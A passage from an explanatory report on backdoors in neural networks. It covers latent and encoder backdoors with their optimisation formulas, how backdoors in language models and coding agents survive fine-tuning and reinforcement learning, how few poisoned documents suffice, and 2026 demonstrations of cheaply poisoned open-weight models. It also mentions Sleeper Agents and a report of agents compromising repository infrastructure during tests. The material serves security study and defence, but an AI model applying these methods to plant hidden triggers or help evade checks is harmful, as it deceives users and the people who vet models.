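Gu and colleagues summarise the result at an amplification factor of 20 as a 3% drop in accuracy on clean images in return for a 25% drop on triggered ones. The 25% figure matches the gap between this network and the honest one on triggered images. The 3% figure is too low, because clean accuracy was 4.4 points below the honest network's and 6.6 points below that of the BadNet without amplification.

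A strict accuracy check could therefore reject the network at factor 20. The shortfall is much easier to miss at factor 10, where the network still misclassifies about half of the triggered signs. Amplifying beyond 50 gains the attacker almost nothing, because accuracy falls about as much on clean signs as on triggered ones. The trigger neurons probably respond slightly to clean signs too, so strong amplification also magnifies those responses.

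### Latent backdoors

To control which wrong answer the retrained model gives, the attacker has to connect the trigger to a class that the downloaded model does not yet have. An ordinary targeted backdoor connects the trigger to one of the model's existing outputs, which is lost when the user discards the output layer. Yao and colleagues instead connect the trigger to the features of a class that the user may add later. They call this a latent backdoor because it has no target output until the user adds that class.

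Suppose an attacker wants to enter an office by posing as a particular employee, and the company has not yet built its face-recognition system. The attacker publishes a network that recognises celebrities, in which a face with the trigger produces nearly the same internal features as the employee's face. The company downloads the network and trains a new output layer on photographs of its staff. The new layer learns to match the employee's features to the employee's name, so it also gives that name to a face with the trigger.

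Yao and colleagues call the published network the teacher and the adapted one the student. The attacker prepares the teacher in five steps:

1. Give the teacher a temporary output layer that includes the target class, and retrain it on images of the target and of other people or objects from a similar task.
2. Choose a layer $K_t$ and compute a trigger pattern that makes other images produce features like the target's at that layer.
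3. Adjust the network's weights to bring the two sets of features still closer together.
4. Put the original output layer back, so that the target class no longer appears in the teacher.
5. Publish the teacher with instructions to freeze at least the first $K_t$ layers.

The attacker fixes the trigger's position and shape with a mask $m$, which is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. If $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, the triggered version of an image $x$ is

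$$A(x)=(1-m)\circ x+m\circ\Delta$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. Let $F_\theta^{K_t}(x)$ be the features at layer $K_t$. Step 2 searches for the $\Delta$ that minimises the mean squared difference between the features of triggered images and those of the target's images. Step 3 then keeps $\Delta$ fixed and trains the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\ell(y,F_\theta(x))+\lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K_t}(A(x)),\,\phi\big)$$

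The first term is the ordinary loss on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. In the second term, $\phi$ is the average of the target's features, $D$ is the mean squared difference, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the backdoor.

If the user freezes the first $K_t$ layers, those layers produce almost the same features for a triggered image as for a genuine image of the target, so the new layers should treat both alike, whatever they learn. Yao and colleagues infer that a student that recognises the target accurately will, with high probability, also misclassify triggered inputs as the target. This inference depends on step 3 having worked well, because the new layers could still separate the two kinds of image if their features differed enough.

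### How well latent backdoors work

Yao and colleagues tested their backdoor on four tasks, using a square trigger that covered 4% of the image. The attacker's images of the target came from the same dataset as the user's training images, but no image appeared in both sets.

| Teacher's task and student's task | Frozen layers | Attack success, 3 to 50 target images | Attack success, 1 target image | Student's clean accuracy, backdoored teacher | Student's clean accuracy, clean teacher |
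|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 to digits 5–9 | 3 of 4 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| German signs to US signs | 6 of 8 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces to other faces | 14 of 16 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Faces to irises | 15 of 16 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The clean accuracies are for the attacks with several target images. Yao and colleagues call them comparable to those from a clean teacher, which is fair for three of the tasks. The face-recognition student, however, misclassified 8.2% of clean images, compared with 2.6% with a clean teacher, and a user who knows roughly what error rate to expect might notice. Injecting the trigger one layer later raised clean accuracy from 91.4% to 94.0% when the user froze 15 layers. But a trigger in a later layer is easier to erase, because the user has to unfreeze fewer layers to reach it.

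The attacker needs little data. In a face recognition test, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with images of eight people other than the target, and 83.6% of the time with images of only two. In another test, it succeeded 100% of the time with four images of each person.

An attacker would often have to find images of the target elsewhere, so Yao and colleagues repeated the attack with photographs from other sources. When they used smartphone pictures of American stop signs, the backdoor worked on every triggered image given to the student. With a single picture, it worked 67.1% of the time on average. For iris recognition, they cropped the target's irises from five headshots found online and trained the student on photographs of eight volunteers, and the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time. For politicians' faces, they used ten online headshots of the target and trained the student on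 frames from YouTube videos, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time.

In the politician test, Yao and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to fool a face-recognition system that will later include the next US president. The attacker doesn't know who will win, so they plant one backdoor for each likely candidate. The attack's success rate stayed close to 100% for up to three targets but fell to 60% for nine.

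### When latent backdoors fail

The attacker can't use just any pattern as the trigger. When Yao and colleagues replaced the computed pattern with 100 random ones in the traffic-sign task, the attack's success rate stayed below 20%. The attacker can therefore choose the trigger's position and size, but mostly has to accept the computed pattern.

The attacker also cannot place the trigger in an arbitrarily early layer. In the four tasks, the earliest layer that worked well was either the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. Earlier layers can have large outputs, around 25,000 numbers in the face network, and the optimisation in step 3 often failed to match so many. Yao and colleagues think that an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed with earlier layers.

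A user can exploit this limit by retraining more layers than the publisher recommends. In the 16-layer face network, with the trigger in layer 14, attack success fell to 0% once retraining changed the layers that carried the backdoor. But people freeze layers because they have little data, and as Yao and colleagues retrained more of the network on the same images, the student's clean accuracy dropped. They suggest that a cautious user try the attack on the downloaded model to find the earliest layer where it works, and retrain from there, though this is a lot of work for someone who downloaded a model to save effort.

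Blurring the inputs disrupts the trigger pattern but also makes the images harder to recognise. To bring attack success below 20%, Yao and colleagues had to blur the faces so much that clean accuracy fell below 65%.

### Frozen image encoders

Many newer vision models are encoders, which output features instead of classes. The user trains a classifier on those features, often without changing the encoder. *BadEncoder* (2021) adapts the latent backdoor to this setup. The attacker needs unlabelled images and at least one reference image of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck. A latent backdoor, by comparison, requires labelled images of other classes from the user's task.

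Let $f$ be the clean encoder, $f'$ the backdoored one, $r$ the reference image and $x\oplus e$ an image with the trigger $e$ added. For a single reference image, the attacker trains $f'$ to minimise

$$-\overline{s(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r))}\;-\;\lambda_1\,s(f'(r),f(r))\;-\;\lambda_2\,\overline{s(f'(x),f(x))}$$

Here $s$ measures how similar two lists of features are, and the bars mean averages over the unlabelled images. The first term makes the features of triggered images resemble those of the truck. The second keeps the truck's features close to those the clean encoder produces, so that the user's classifier is likely to recognise the truck. The third preserves the features of ordinary images and therefore clean accuracy.

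With CLIP as the encoder and a new classifier for German traffic signs, the attack worked on 99.33% of triggered images. Accuracy on images without the trigger was 82.14%, compared with 82.36% for the encoder without the backdoor. A single encoder could also carry backdoors for three tasks, each with its own trigger, and each backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered images.

The attack's success depends heavily on the reference image. In one test, one photograph of a truck gave a success rate of 99.73%, a second gave 11.64% and a third gave 0.23%. The user's classifier had misclassified the second and third trucks, so making other images resemble them did not produce the answer "truck". The attacker cannot check this in advance without the user's classifier, but can use several reference images. Using all three gave a success rate of 99.24%.

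In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) reproduced five published backdoors in a version of CLIP and kept each model frozen while they changed how a downstream system used it. For four of the backdoors, including the one from *BadEncoder*, they trained a classifier on the frozen model's image features. All four classifiers gave the attacker's answer on at least 99.9% of triggered images. These tests all used CIFAR-10, a ten-class benchmark, so they provide little evidence about users whose task differs from the one the attacker expected.

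A backdoor that works perfectly in a classifier may do nothing when the same model is used for another task. When Xiang and colleagues used the same four models to match images with text, the attacker's success score was at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also swapped encoders between clean and backdoored models. For three of the attacks, a backdoored image encoder paired with a clean text encoder still gave the attacker's answer more than 99.9% of the time, while the reverse combination did so only about 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. The backdoor therefore affects only systems that use features from the encoder containing it.

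An encoder without classes is also harder to scan for backdoors. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) notes that several detectors designed for classifiers need to know the downstream task and its possible target classes. Neither is easy to work out from the encoder alone.

### What the user's task and data must preserve

The trigger has to survive any changes the user makes to an image before it enters the network. Gu and colleagues assume that the original and adapted networks take inputs of the same size, and a user with frozen layers will usually resize images to fit. Resizing can make a small trigger too faint for the network to detect, and cropping might remove one in a corner. In *BadEncoder*'s tests on images 32 pixels wide, the smallest reliable trigger was a square 3 pixels wide for house numbers but 10 pixels wide, nearly a tenth of the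 image's area, for German traffic signs.

For the backdoor to survive, the new task must also use features like those the attacker prepared for. Users normally freeze layers when the old and new tasks are similar, because the old features would otherwise be of little use. That similarity also helps the attacker. The tasks can still differ if the attacker anticipates the new one. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor in a face network carried over to iris recognition because the attacker had prepared the network with other people's iris images.

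If the attacker guesses wrong about the user's images, the attack can fail even when the class names match. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) prepared a backdoor for photographs of house numbers. It redirected 45.2% of triggered images when the user's task was also house numbers, but only 0.04% when the user trained on handwritten digits. Those users retrained the whole network, so the drop might be smaller with frozen layers. If the user never adds the target class, a latent backdoor cannot produce the attacker's chosen answer. It could still cause errors, because the frozen layers would misrepresent triggered images, but Yao and colleagues did not measure this.

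Finally, the backdoor survives only if the user leaves the layers that carry it unchanged. When Jin and colleagues tested latent backdoors on two newer encoders and retrained every layer, the trigger redirected fewer than 3% of images to the attacker's class.

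## Does a backdoor survive when the user retrains all the weights?

Retraining all the weights on clean data usually weakens a backdoor but does not reliably remove it. In recent experiments, the attack's success rate after retraining ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how the attacker planted the backdoor and what data the user trained on.

A backdoor can survive full fine-tuning, in which the user updates every weight and no frozen layers protect the trigger detector. Researchers have studied such backdoors since at least 2020, when Kurita, Michel and Neubig described weight poisoning, in which an attacker publishes pretrained language-model weights that keep a backdoor after the user fine-tunes them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that standard safety training could leave them in place. *Poisoning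 Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that those backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

The user's data rarely contains the trigger, so training seldom penalises the model for responding to it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a coding model on thousands of ordinary programming tasks, and the backdoor is triggered by a comment that no programmer would normally write. None of the company's examples shows that comment followed by a harmless command, so the loss does not directly penalise the backdoor.

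The effect is clearest in Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, where the backdoor is an extra weight $c$ along a direction in which clean inputs never vary. Each clean example changes the classifier's weights only in the direction of that example, so clean training never changes $c$. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and would eventually erase the backdoor. But with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.01, weight decay shrinks a weight by only 0.15% over 3,000 updates.

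In a deep network, ordinary and triggered inputs pass through many of the same weights, so clean training does affect the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of a single update. Let $L_{cl}$ be the loss on the user's clean data and $L_{bd}$ the loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's chosen output, so that a strong backdoor has a low $L_{bd}$. Their gradients are $G_{cl}$ and $G_{bd}$. An update with learning rate $\gamma$ moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta-\gamma G_{cl}$, and

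$$L_{bd}(\theta-\gamma G_{cl})\approx L_{bd}(\theta)-\gamma\,\langle G_{bd},G_{cl}\rangle$$

If the product of the gradients is negative, the update weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, as in the linear example, the backdoor is unchanged. If it is positive, the update strengthens the backdoor, even though the user's data contains no trigger.

A backdoor's survival should therefore depend on its initial strength and on whether clean updates strengthen or weaken it. Zhan and colleagues tested this by making many variants of one backdoored coding model with 7 billion parameters. Among variants whose gradient product was close to zero, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, success was generally higher when the clean gradient was more favourable to the backdoor. The formula only describes small steps, and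 the gradients change during training, so the starting values cannot predict the whole run.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) also reports that aligning the clean and backdoor objectives helps a backdoor last. The researchers planted backdoors in a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews. When the trigger was made of rare tokens, the clean and backdoor gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.20 (1 means they point the same way), and attack success fell from 100% to 70%. A trigger chosen to align the gradients raised the similarity to 0.60, and attack success stayed at 100%.

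A similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so by Zhan and colleagues' formula the first backdoor should have become stronger. The mismatch probably arises because Cui and colleagues measured the gradients at the output of the model's last layer, not across all the weights. Their measure seems useful for comparing triggers but doesn't predict whether a particular backdoor will strengthen or weaken.

### Weights that barely move

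Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change, but some hardly change. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning on several sets of clean tasks. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the robot's own position. This makes sense because objects such as mugs look much the same in any task, while a new task may need new movements.

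Zhou and colleagues' backdoor makes a robot fail when a certain object, such as a blue mug, is in view. How well the backdoor survived fine-tuning depended heavily on which weights held it. After clean fine-tuning on simulated tasks, the attack scored 95.3% when the backdoor was in the parts of the model that stay stable during fine-tuning, 42.2% when it was spread across the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. Without the trigger, the model with the backdoor in its stable parts completed 95.0% of tasks, compared with 96.4% for a model without a backdoor.

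These scores are not ordinary attack success rates. Let $s_t$ and $s_c$ be the shares of tasks that the backdoored model completes with and without the trigger, and let $s'_t$ and $s'_c$ be the same shares for a model without a backdoor. The score, capped at 100%, is

$$\left(1-\frac{s_t}{s'_t}\right)\cdot\frac{s_c}{s'_c}$$

The attack's score rises when the trigger makes the robot fail, whether or not the robot makes the movement the attacker wanted. On a real robot arm the attack scored 79.8%, but the tasks were hard, and even the model without a backdoor completed only about 29% of them. The trigger reduced the backdoored model's completion rate from about 28% to about 5%. This drop of 23 percentage points is large, but smaller than the score might suggest.

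### What erodes a backdoor

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor by changing weights that the backdoor shares with ordinary tasks. In their main experiment, Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. When a certain comment appeared in the code or task description, the agent tried to upload a file of passwords to the attacker. They then fine-tuned each agent for 3,000 updates on successful solutions to other programming tasks. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model.

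The product of the gradients was negative in all three models before fine-tuning, so updates on clean data pushed against the backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the weakest push against it, and it kept the most attack success. This fits the theory, but three models are too few to confirm it.

Further training on the same data barely weakened the backdoor. In the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the original tasks lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 20% to 17%. From about that point, Zhan and colleagues continued training on either the old data or new data. The success rate stayed at 16% with the old data but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on the new data. A model that already fits its training examples has small gradients, so repeating them changes it little. But the new data may have worked for another reason, because it consisted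 of failed attempts at tasks, while the old data contained only successful ones.

Training against the hidden behaviour weakens a backdoor much faster, even when the training examples don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo that made it answer English questions in German. They then fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, and 100 examples brought attack success below 30%. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, 2,000 such examples reduced it almost to zero. A user who doesn't know what the backdoor does would find suitable examples only by luck, although ordinary safety training might supply them if the backdoor makes a model answer harmful requests.

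Clean data can also contain the trigger by accident. The *MetaBackdoor* attack makes a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's private instructions, when the input exceeds a certain length. The attacker planted the backdoor using programming tasks, and the user then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate fell from as much as 100% to about 40%. The news data probably included articles long enough to trigger the backdoor, each paired with a correct topic, so some of the training may have directly taught the model to respond normally to long inputs. The user would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor, because the model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean model.

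### Preference training and reinforcement learning

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, developers often use preference training and reinforcement learning. Preference training teaches the model which of two answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing tasks. Neither reliably removes what remains of a backdoor after supervised fine-tuning.

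After fine-tuning their three coding agents, Zhan and colleagues trained them with 150 reinforcement learning updates. Attack success was then 7%, 20% and 8%, almost the same as before. In a separate test that placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, but with only 100 test prompts, that increase could be due to chance.

Reinforcement learning probably had little chance of removing the backdoor. It used a hundredth of the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning and a twentieth as many updates, so the weights can't have moved very far. The reward also depended only on whether the agent solved the programming task, and the training tasks did not contain the trigger, so the agent never lost reward for uploading passwords.

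A user might still have rejected the largest agent for poor performance. The original model solved 33.7% of the benchmark's programming tasks, but planting the backdoor reduced this to 6.7%, and it fell to 4.7% after all the clean training. The 7-billion-parameter agent improved from 4.3% to 9.0% over the same training, so a user who watched only its progress would have been satisfied.

### Backdoors from poisoned pretraining data

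A backdoor can also enter a language model through pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from web text. Unlike an attacker who publishes finished weights, one who posts poisoned documents online cannot test or repair the backdoor before the model's release. The backdoor has to survive the developer's training as well as the user's.

Hu and colleagues tested their command-line backdoor after each of these stages. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which occurs naturally, the largest model produced the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place in the input, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

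Supervised fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. Attack success was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the finished agent's command format. Once fine-tuning on clean data taught it that format, it could also produce the attacker's command correctly.

Larger models kept more of the backdoor. The table shows attack success at the end of training for models whose pretraining data contained 0.1% poisoned text.

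| Model size | File path with the company's name | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All these results count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ per attempt, the success rate would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$, so a $p$ of 7.9% would give 92.7%. If some prompts are more vulnerable than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher to reach the same rate. The 92.7% therefore can't be compared directly with Zhan and colleagues' 20%, which is based on one attempt per prompt.

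How the poisoned documents were written also affected whether the backdoor survived. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose, produced the 92.7% result. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that later training replaces the conversational habits a model learned from such samples but does not contradict the stated fact.

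### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

An attacker may need about the same number of poisoned documents to backdoor a large language model as a small one. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more clean text, as is usual, but the number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500 whatever the model's size. The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

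The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier research had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The number may stay constant because larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the extra clean data.

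Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack success rate roughly followed the formula

$$\text{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for a dataset of 100,000. The attacker could make up the difference with three or four more poisoned examples. Other formulas could fit the same results, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

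The constant number of poisoned documents matters mainly to attackers who can only contribute data. Someone who publishes weights can use as many poisoned examples as they like, or edit the weights without using any. Souly and colleagues tested their 250-document gibberish backdoor on models straight after pretraining, so they did not show that it would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In separate experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language.

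More complicated behaviour may take many more documents. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments. When they cut this to 2,500, ten times Souly and colleagues' 250, the rare string produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. The two studies planted different behaviours and tested them at different stages, so the results don't contradict each other, but some backdoors clearly need more than 250 documents.

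### Why the results conflict

The table compares attack success before and after clean training. The three attacks by Cui and colleagues all used the same model and the same later training.

| Experiment | Model | Later training | Clean performance afterwards | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, rare-token trigger | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Film reviews, then maths and programming | 93.4% on reviews (92.4% without a backdoor) | 87% | 2% |
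| Cui and colleagues, direct weight edit | Same | Same | 89.5% on reviews | 49% | 55% |
| Cui and colleagues, aligned trigger | Same | Same | 92.5% on reviews | 100% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Programming tasks, then reinforcement learning | 9.0% of tasks solved | 100% | 20% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Language model | News classification | 91.55% (91.68% without a backdoor) | Up to 100% | About 40% |
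| Zhou and colleagues | OpenVLA, 7 billion parameters | Simulated robot tasks | 95.0% of tasks completed (96.4% without a backdoor) | – | 95.3%, based on failed tasks |
| Hu and colleagues, file-path trigger | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Instructions, preferences, reinforcement learning | 11.5% of commands exactly right (11.9% without a backdoor) | Low | 92.7%, in 32 attempts |

Cui and colleagues write that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effect, but their detailed results across three models range from no loss to total loss. The backdoor made with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly, largely survived, but it had worked only about half the time before retraining.

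Differences in the length of training explain some of the conflict. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the poisoned examples first, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced attack success almost to zero. The developer in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had only 5,000 examples and went through them several times. The choice of examples matters too. An earlier version of Zhan and colleagues' experiment divided the same collection of programming tasks differently. Attack success after fine-tuning was 40% in that version and 20% in the later one for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 49% and 8% for the smallest model.

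Retraining on data similar to the original task can weaken a backdoor or help it survive. Training on clean film reviews cut the success rate of Cui and colleagues' rare-token trigger in the Llama model from 87% to 4%, before the user had trained on anything else. But in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the aligned trigger still worked every time after the user trained on maths and programming with some clean reviews mixed in, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an old skill. Without the reviews, attack success fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell from 87.8% to 80.8%.

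Clean data can weaken some triggers more than others. When the *MetaBackdoor* researchers mixed 100 correctly labelled examples of the triggering length into the poisoned training data, a trigger that required one exact length worked 78% of the time. A trigger that accepted any length above a minimum worked 95% of the time, perhaps because the 100 examples covered only a small part of its range.

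Whether a backdoor survives also depends on what it makes the model do. Souly and colleagues cite pretraining experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while those that bypassed safety rules mostly did not. Safety training counteracts backdoors that bypass safety rules because it teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it includes little that would counteract backdoors that produce gibberish.

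Model size has no consistent effect on how well a backdoor survives. Backdoors lasted better in larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments and in *Sleeper Agents*. But Cui and colleagues' rare-token trigger kept 70% of its effect in their smallest model after training on clean reviews, and less than 5% in the two larger ones. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor lasted best in the middle-sized model.

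A perfect success rate at release also doesn't reliably predict how long a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues planted the same language-switching backdoor using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data. All three worked almost every time at first, but they faded at different speeds during clean training. The model can keep growing more confident in the attacker's output after the success rate reaches 100%, which makes the backdoor harder to erase.

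Results for ordinary backdoors may therefore understate what a determined publisher could do. Zhan and colleagues prepared their backdoor for later training before releasing the model, without access to the developer's data. This raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 8% to 21% and 7% to 37% in the other two. These attackers knew that the developer would train a coding agent and which software would run it. In Cui and colleagues' study, the attackers did not know the later tasks, but their near-perfect results depended partly on the user continuing to train on film reviews.

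## How do backdoored models reach users, and what can a user check?

Backdoored models can reach users through the same public repositories as clean ones. A user can check who published a file, whether it has changed since publication, and whether its weights show known signs of tampering. None of these checks can establish that a model has no backdoor, so what the user lets the model do also matters.

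### From upload to deployment

In 2017 many people got pretrained models from the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 models for the image-recognition software Caffe. Each entry typically linked to a description with a download address for the weights and a hash, or fingerprint, of the file. Gu and colleagues described how an attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model, or point an existing entry at one, and supply a matching hash. An attacker could also replace the file on the server that hosted it.

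A hash would have exposed a replaced file, but only to people who checked it. Caffe's download script checked the hash automatically, but people who downloaded the weights by hand might not have. Gu and colleagues found 22 model descriptions with no hash. For Network in Network, a popular model with 49 stars and 24 comments, the listed hash did not match the file, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The mismatch may have had an innocent cause, but users would probably have missed tampering too.

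The best-known repository is Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. It keeps a version history, lists hashes for large files and scans uploads for malware. But anyone with an account can publish a model, and users can misread an account name. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security uploaded an altered language model under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed in 2025 that an attacker could also register the name of a deleted account, and software that still requested the old model would then download the attacker's.

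Users often download a modified version of a model instead of the developer's own release. Zeng and colleagues note that people who run AI agents often use a fine-tuned version, a merger of several models, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The user then connects the model to a program that carries out its commands. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can run on a model from Hugging Face, a company's own registry or a colleague, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026).

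### What a hash or signature proves

A user checks a hash by computing it from the downloaded file and comparing it with the one the publisher announced. With a modern hash function, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so a match means the user has the file the publisher described. This assumes the announced hash is genuine. If it is on the same site as the file, an intruder might replace both. Intruders can breach repositories. Zeng and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure in July 2026, during internal security tests with some safeguards switched off.

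A digital signature is harder to replace, because an intruder without the publisher's signing key cannot sign a substitute. A valid signature shows whose key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not how the model behaves. A malicious publisher can sign a backdoored model, and an honest one can do so unknowingly if someone poisoned the training data or an employee edited the weights before release.

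Adapters create another gap. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. In the common LoRA method, a layer's weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 16 wide, the adapter adds 131,072 numbers to a layer that has 16.8 million. The file containing $W$ stays exactly as the developer released it, so its hash and signature remain valid even if $BA$ adds a backdoor. A user who verifies the base model therefore still has to decide whether to trust the adapter's publisher.

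### Malicious code and malicious weights

Microsoft distinguishes malware hidden in a downloaded model's files, which can run as soon as the user loads the model, from backdoors in the weights, which only change what the model outputs.

A model file can carry malware if its format allows instructions as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save models, lets a file run arbitrary code when a program opens it. The newer safetensors format prevents this attack by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. Ordinary malware scanners can also look for suspicious code, and Microsoft offers this scanning for prominent models on its own platform.

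Safer file formats and malware scans do not protect against a backdoor in a model's weights. The Lazarus attack by Zeng and colleagues changes no code, and any malware arrives only after the trigger makes the agent download it, so scanning the model file when the user downloads it would find only numbers.

### Demonstrations in 2026

Planting a backdoor in someone else's open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) now costs very little. The most detailed low-cost demonstration is Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from AISLE, a company that sells AI security software. Mada trained adapters for five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. With the adapter, each model repaired security flaws correctly in any project, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, it also inserted a harmless line that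 printed "Hacked".

The trigger was the project itself, which the models could recognise from file paths and coding style. To make the trigger this specific, Mada used 2,500 training examples, of which 802 were Linux repairs with the extra line. Another 787 repaired similar flaws in other C programs and operating systems without adding the line. Had these been left out, a model might have learned to insert the line into any C code. The remaining examples were mostly repairs in other programming languages.

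All five models inserted the line in every one of 613 tests on kernel code, and in none of 328 tests on other code. The original models never inserted it. Given the number of tests, the backdoor could still fail up to about 0.5% of the time on kernel code and insert the line up to about 0.9% of the time in other code. The backdoor also worked on kernel files left out of the training data, though those 463 tests used only four files. Every test was a request for a security repair in much the same format, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would work when a programmer asks for something else, such as a new feature.

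The share of poisoned examples was 32%. An attacker who only contributes data could expect a far smaller share, but someone who publishes an adapter can choose any percentage.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026) reports that it took about an hour. *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, adds that ten training examples were enough and that the backdoor let an outsider run programs on the user's machine (remote code execution).

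Ten examples is fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, but those documents had to take effect despite all the clean text in pretraining. A person who fine-tunes a finished model decides how much clean data to include and how often to repeat the poisoned examples. For a different fine-tuning backdoor, Souly and colleagues' formula gives ten poisoned examples a success rate of about 19% in a dataset of 1,000 and 31% in a dataset of 100.

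Microsoft published two pieces of work on the subject in November 2026, Lazarus and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). *Trained to betray* describes how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

| Demonstration | Change to the model | Cost | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mada | Adapter trained on 2,500 examples | About $30 of computing; 14 minutes to a few hours | Five, with 8 to 117 billion parameters | Extra line in 100% of Linux kernel repairs and 0% of others |
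| Paxton-Fear | Training on ten examples | Under $100; about an hour | One open-weight model | Remote code execution |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fewer than ten neurons edited | As few as 23 example runs | Three, with 8 to 31 billion parameters | With 23 runs, attacker's command in 98.8% of triggered tests on the smallest model and 51.0% on Qwen3.6-27B |

The first two costs cover only the change to the model. The attacker must also persuade someone to download it and make sure the trigger appears. Kernel developers supply the Linux backdoor's trigger whenever they open a file, but they could also notice the backdoor then, at least when the inserted line says "Hacked". A subtle security flaw would be harder to notice, and perhaps harder to train a model to insert.

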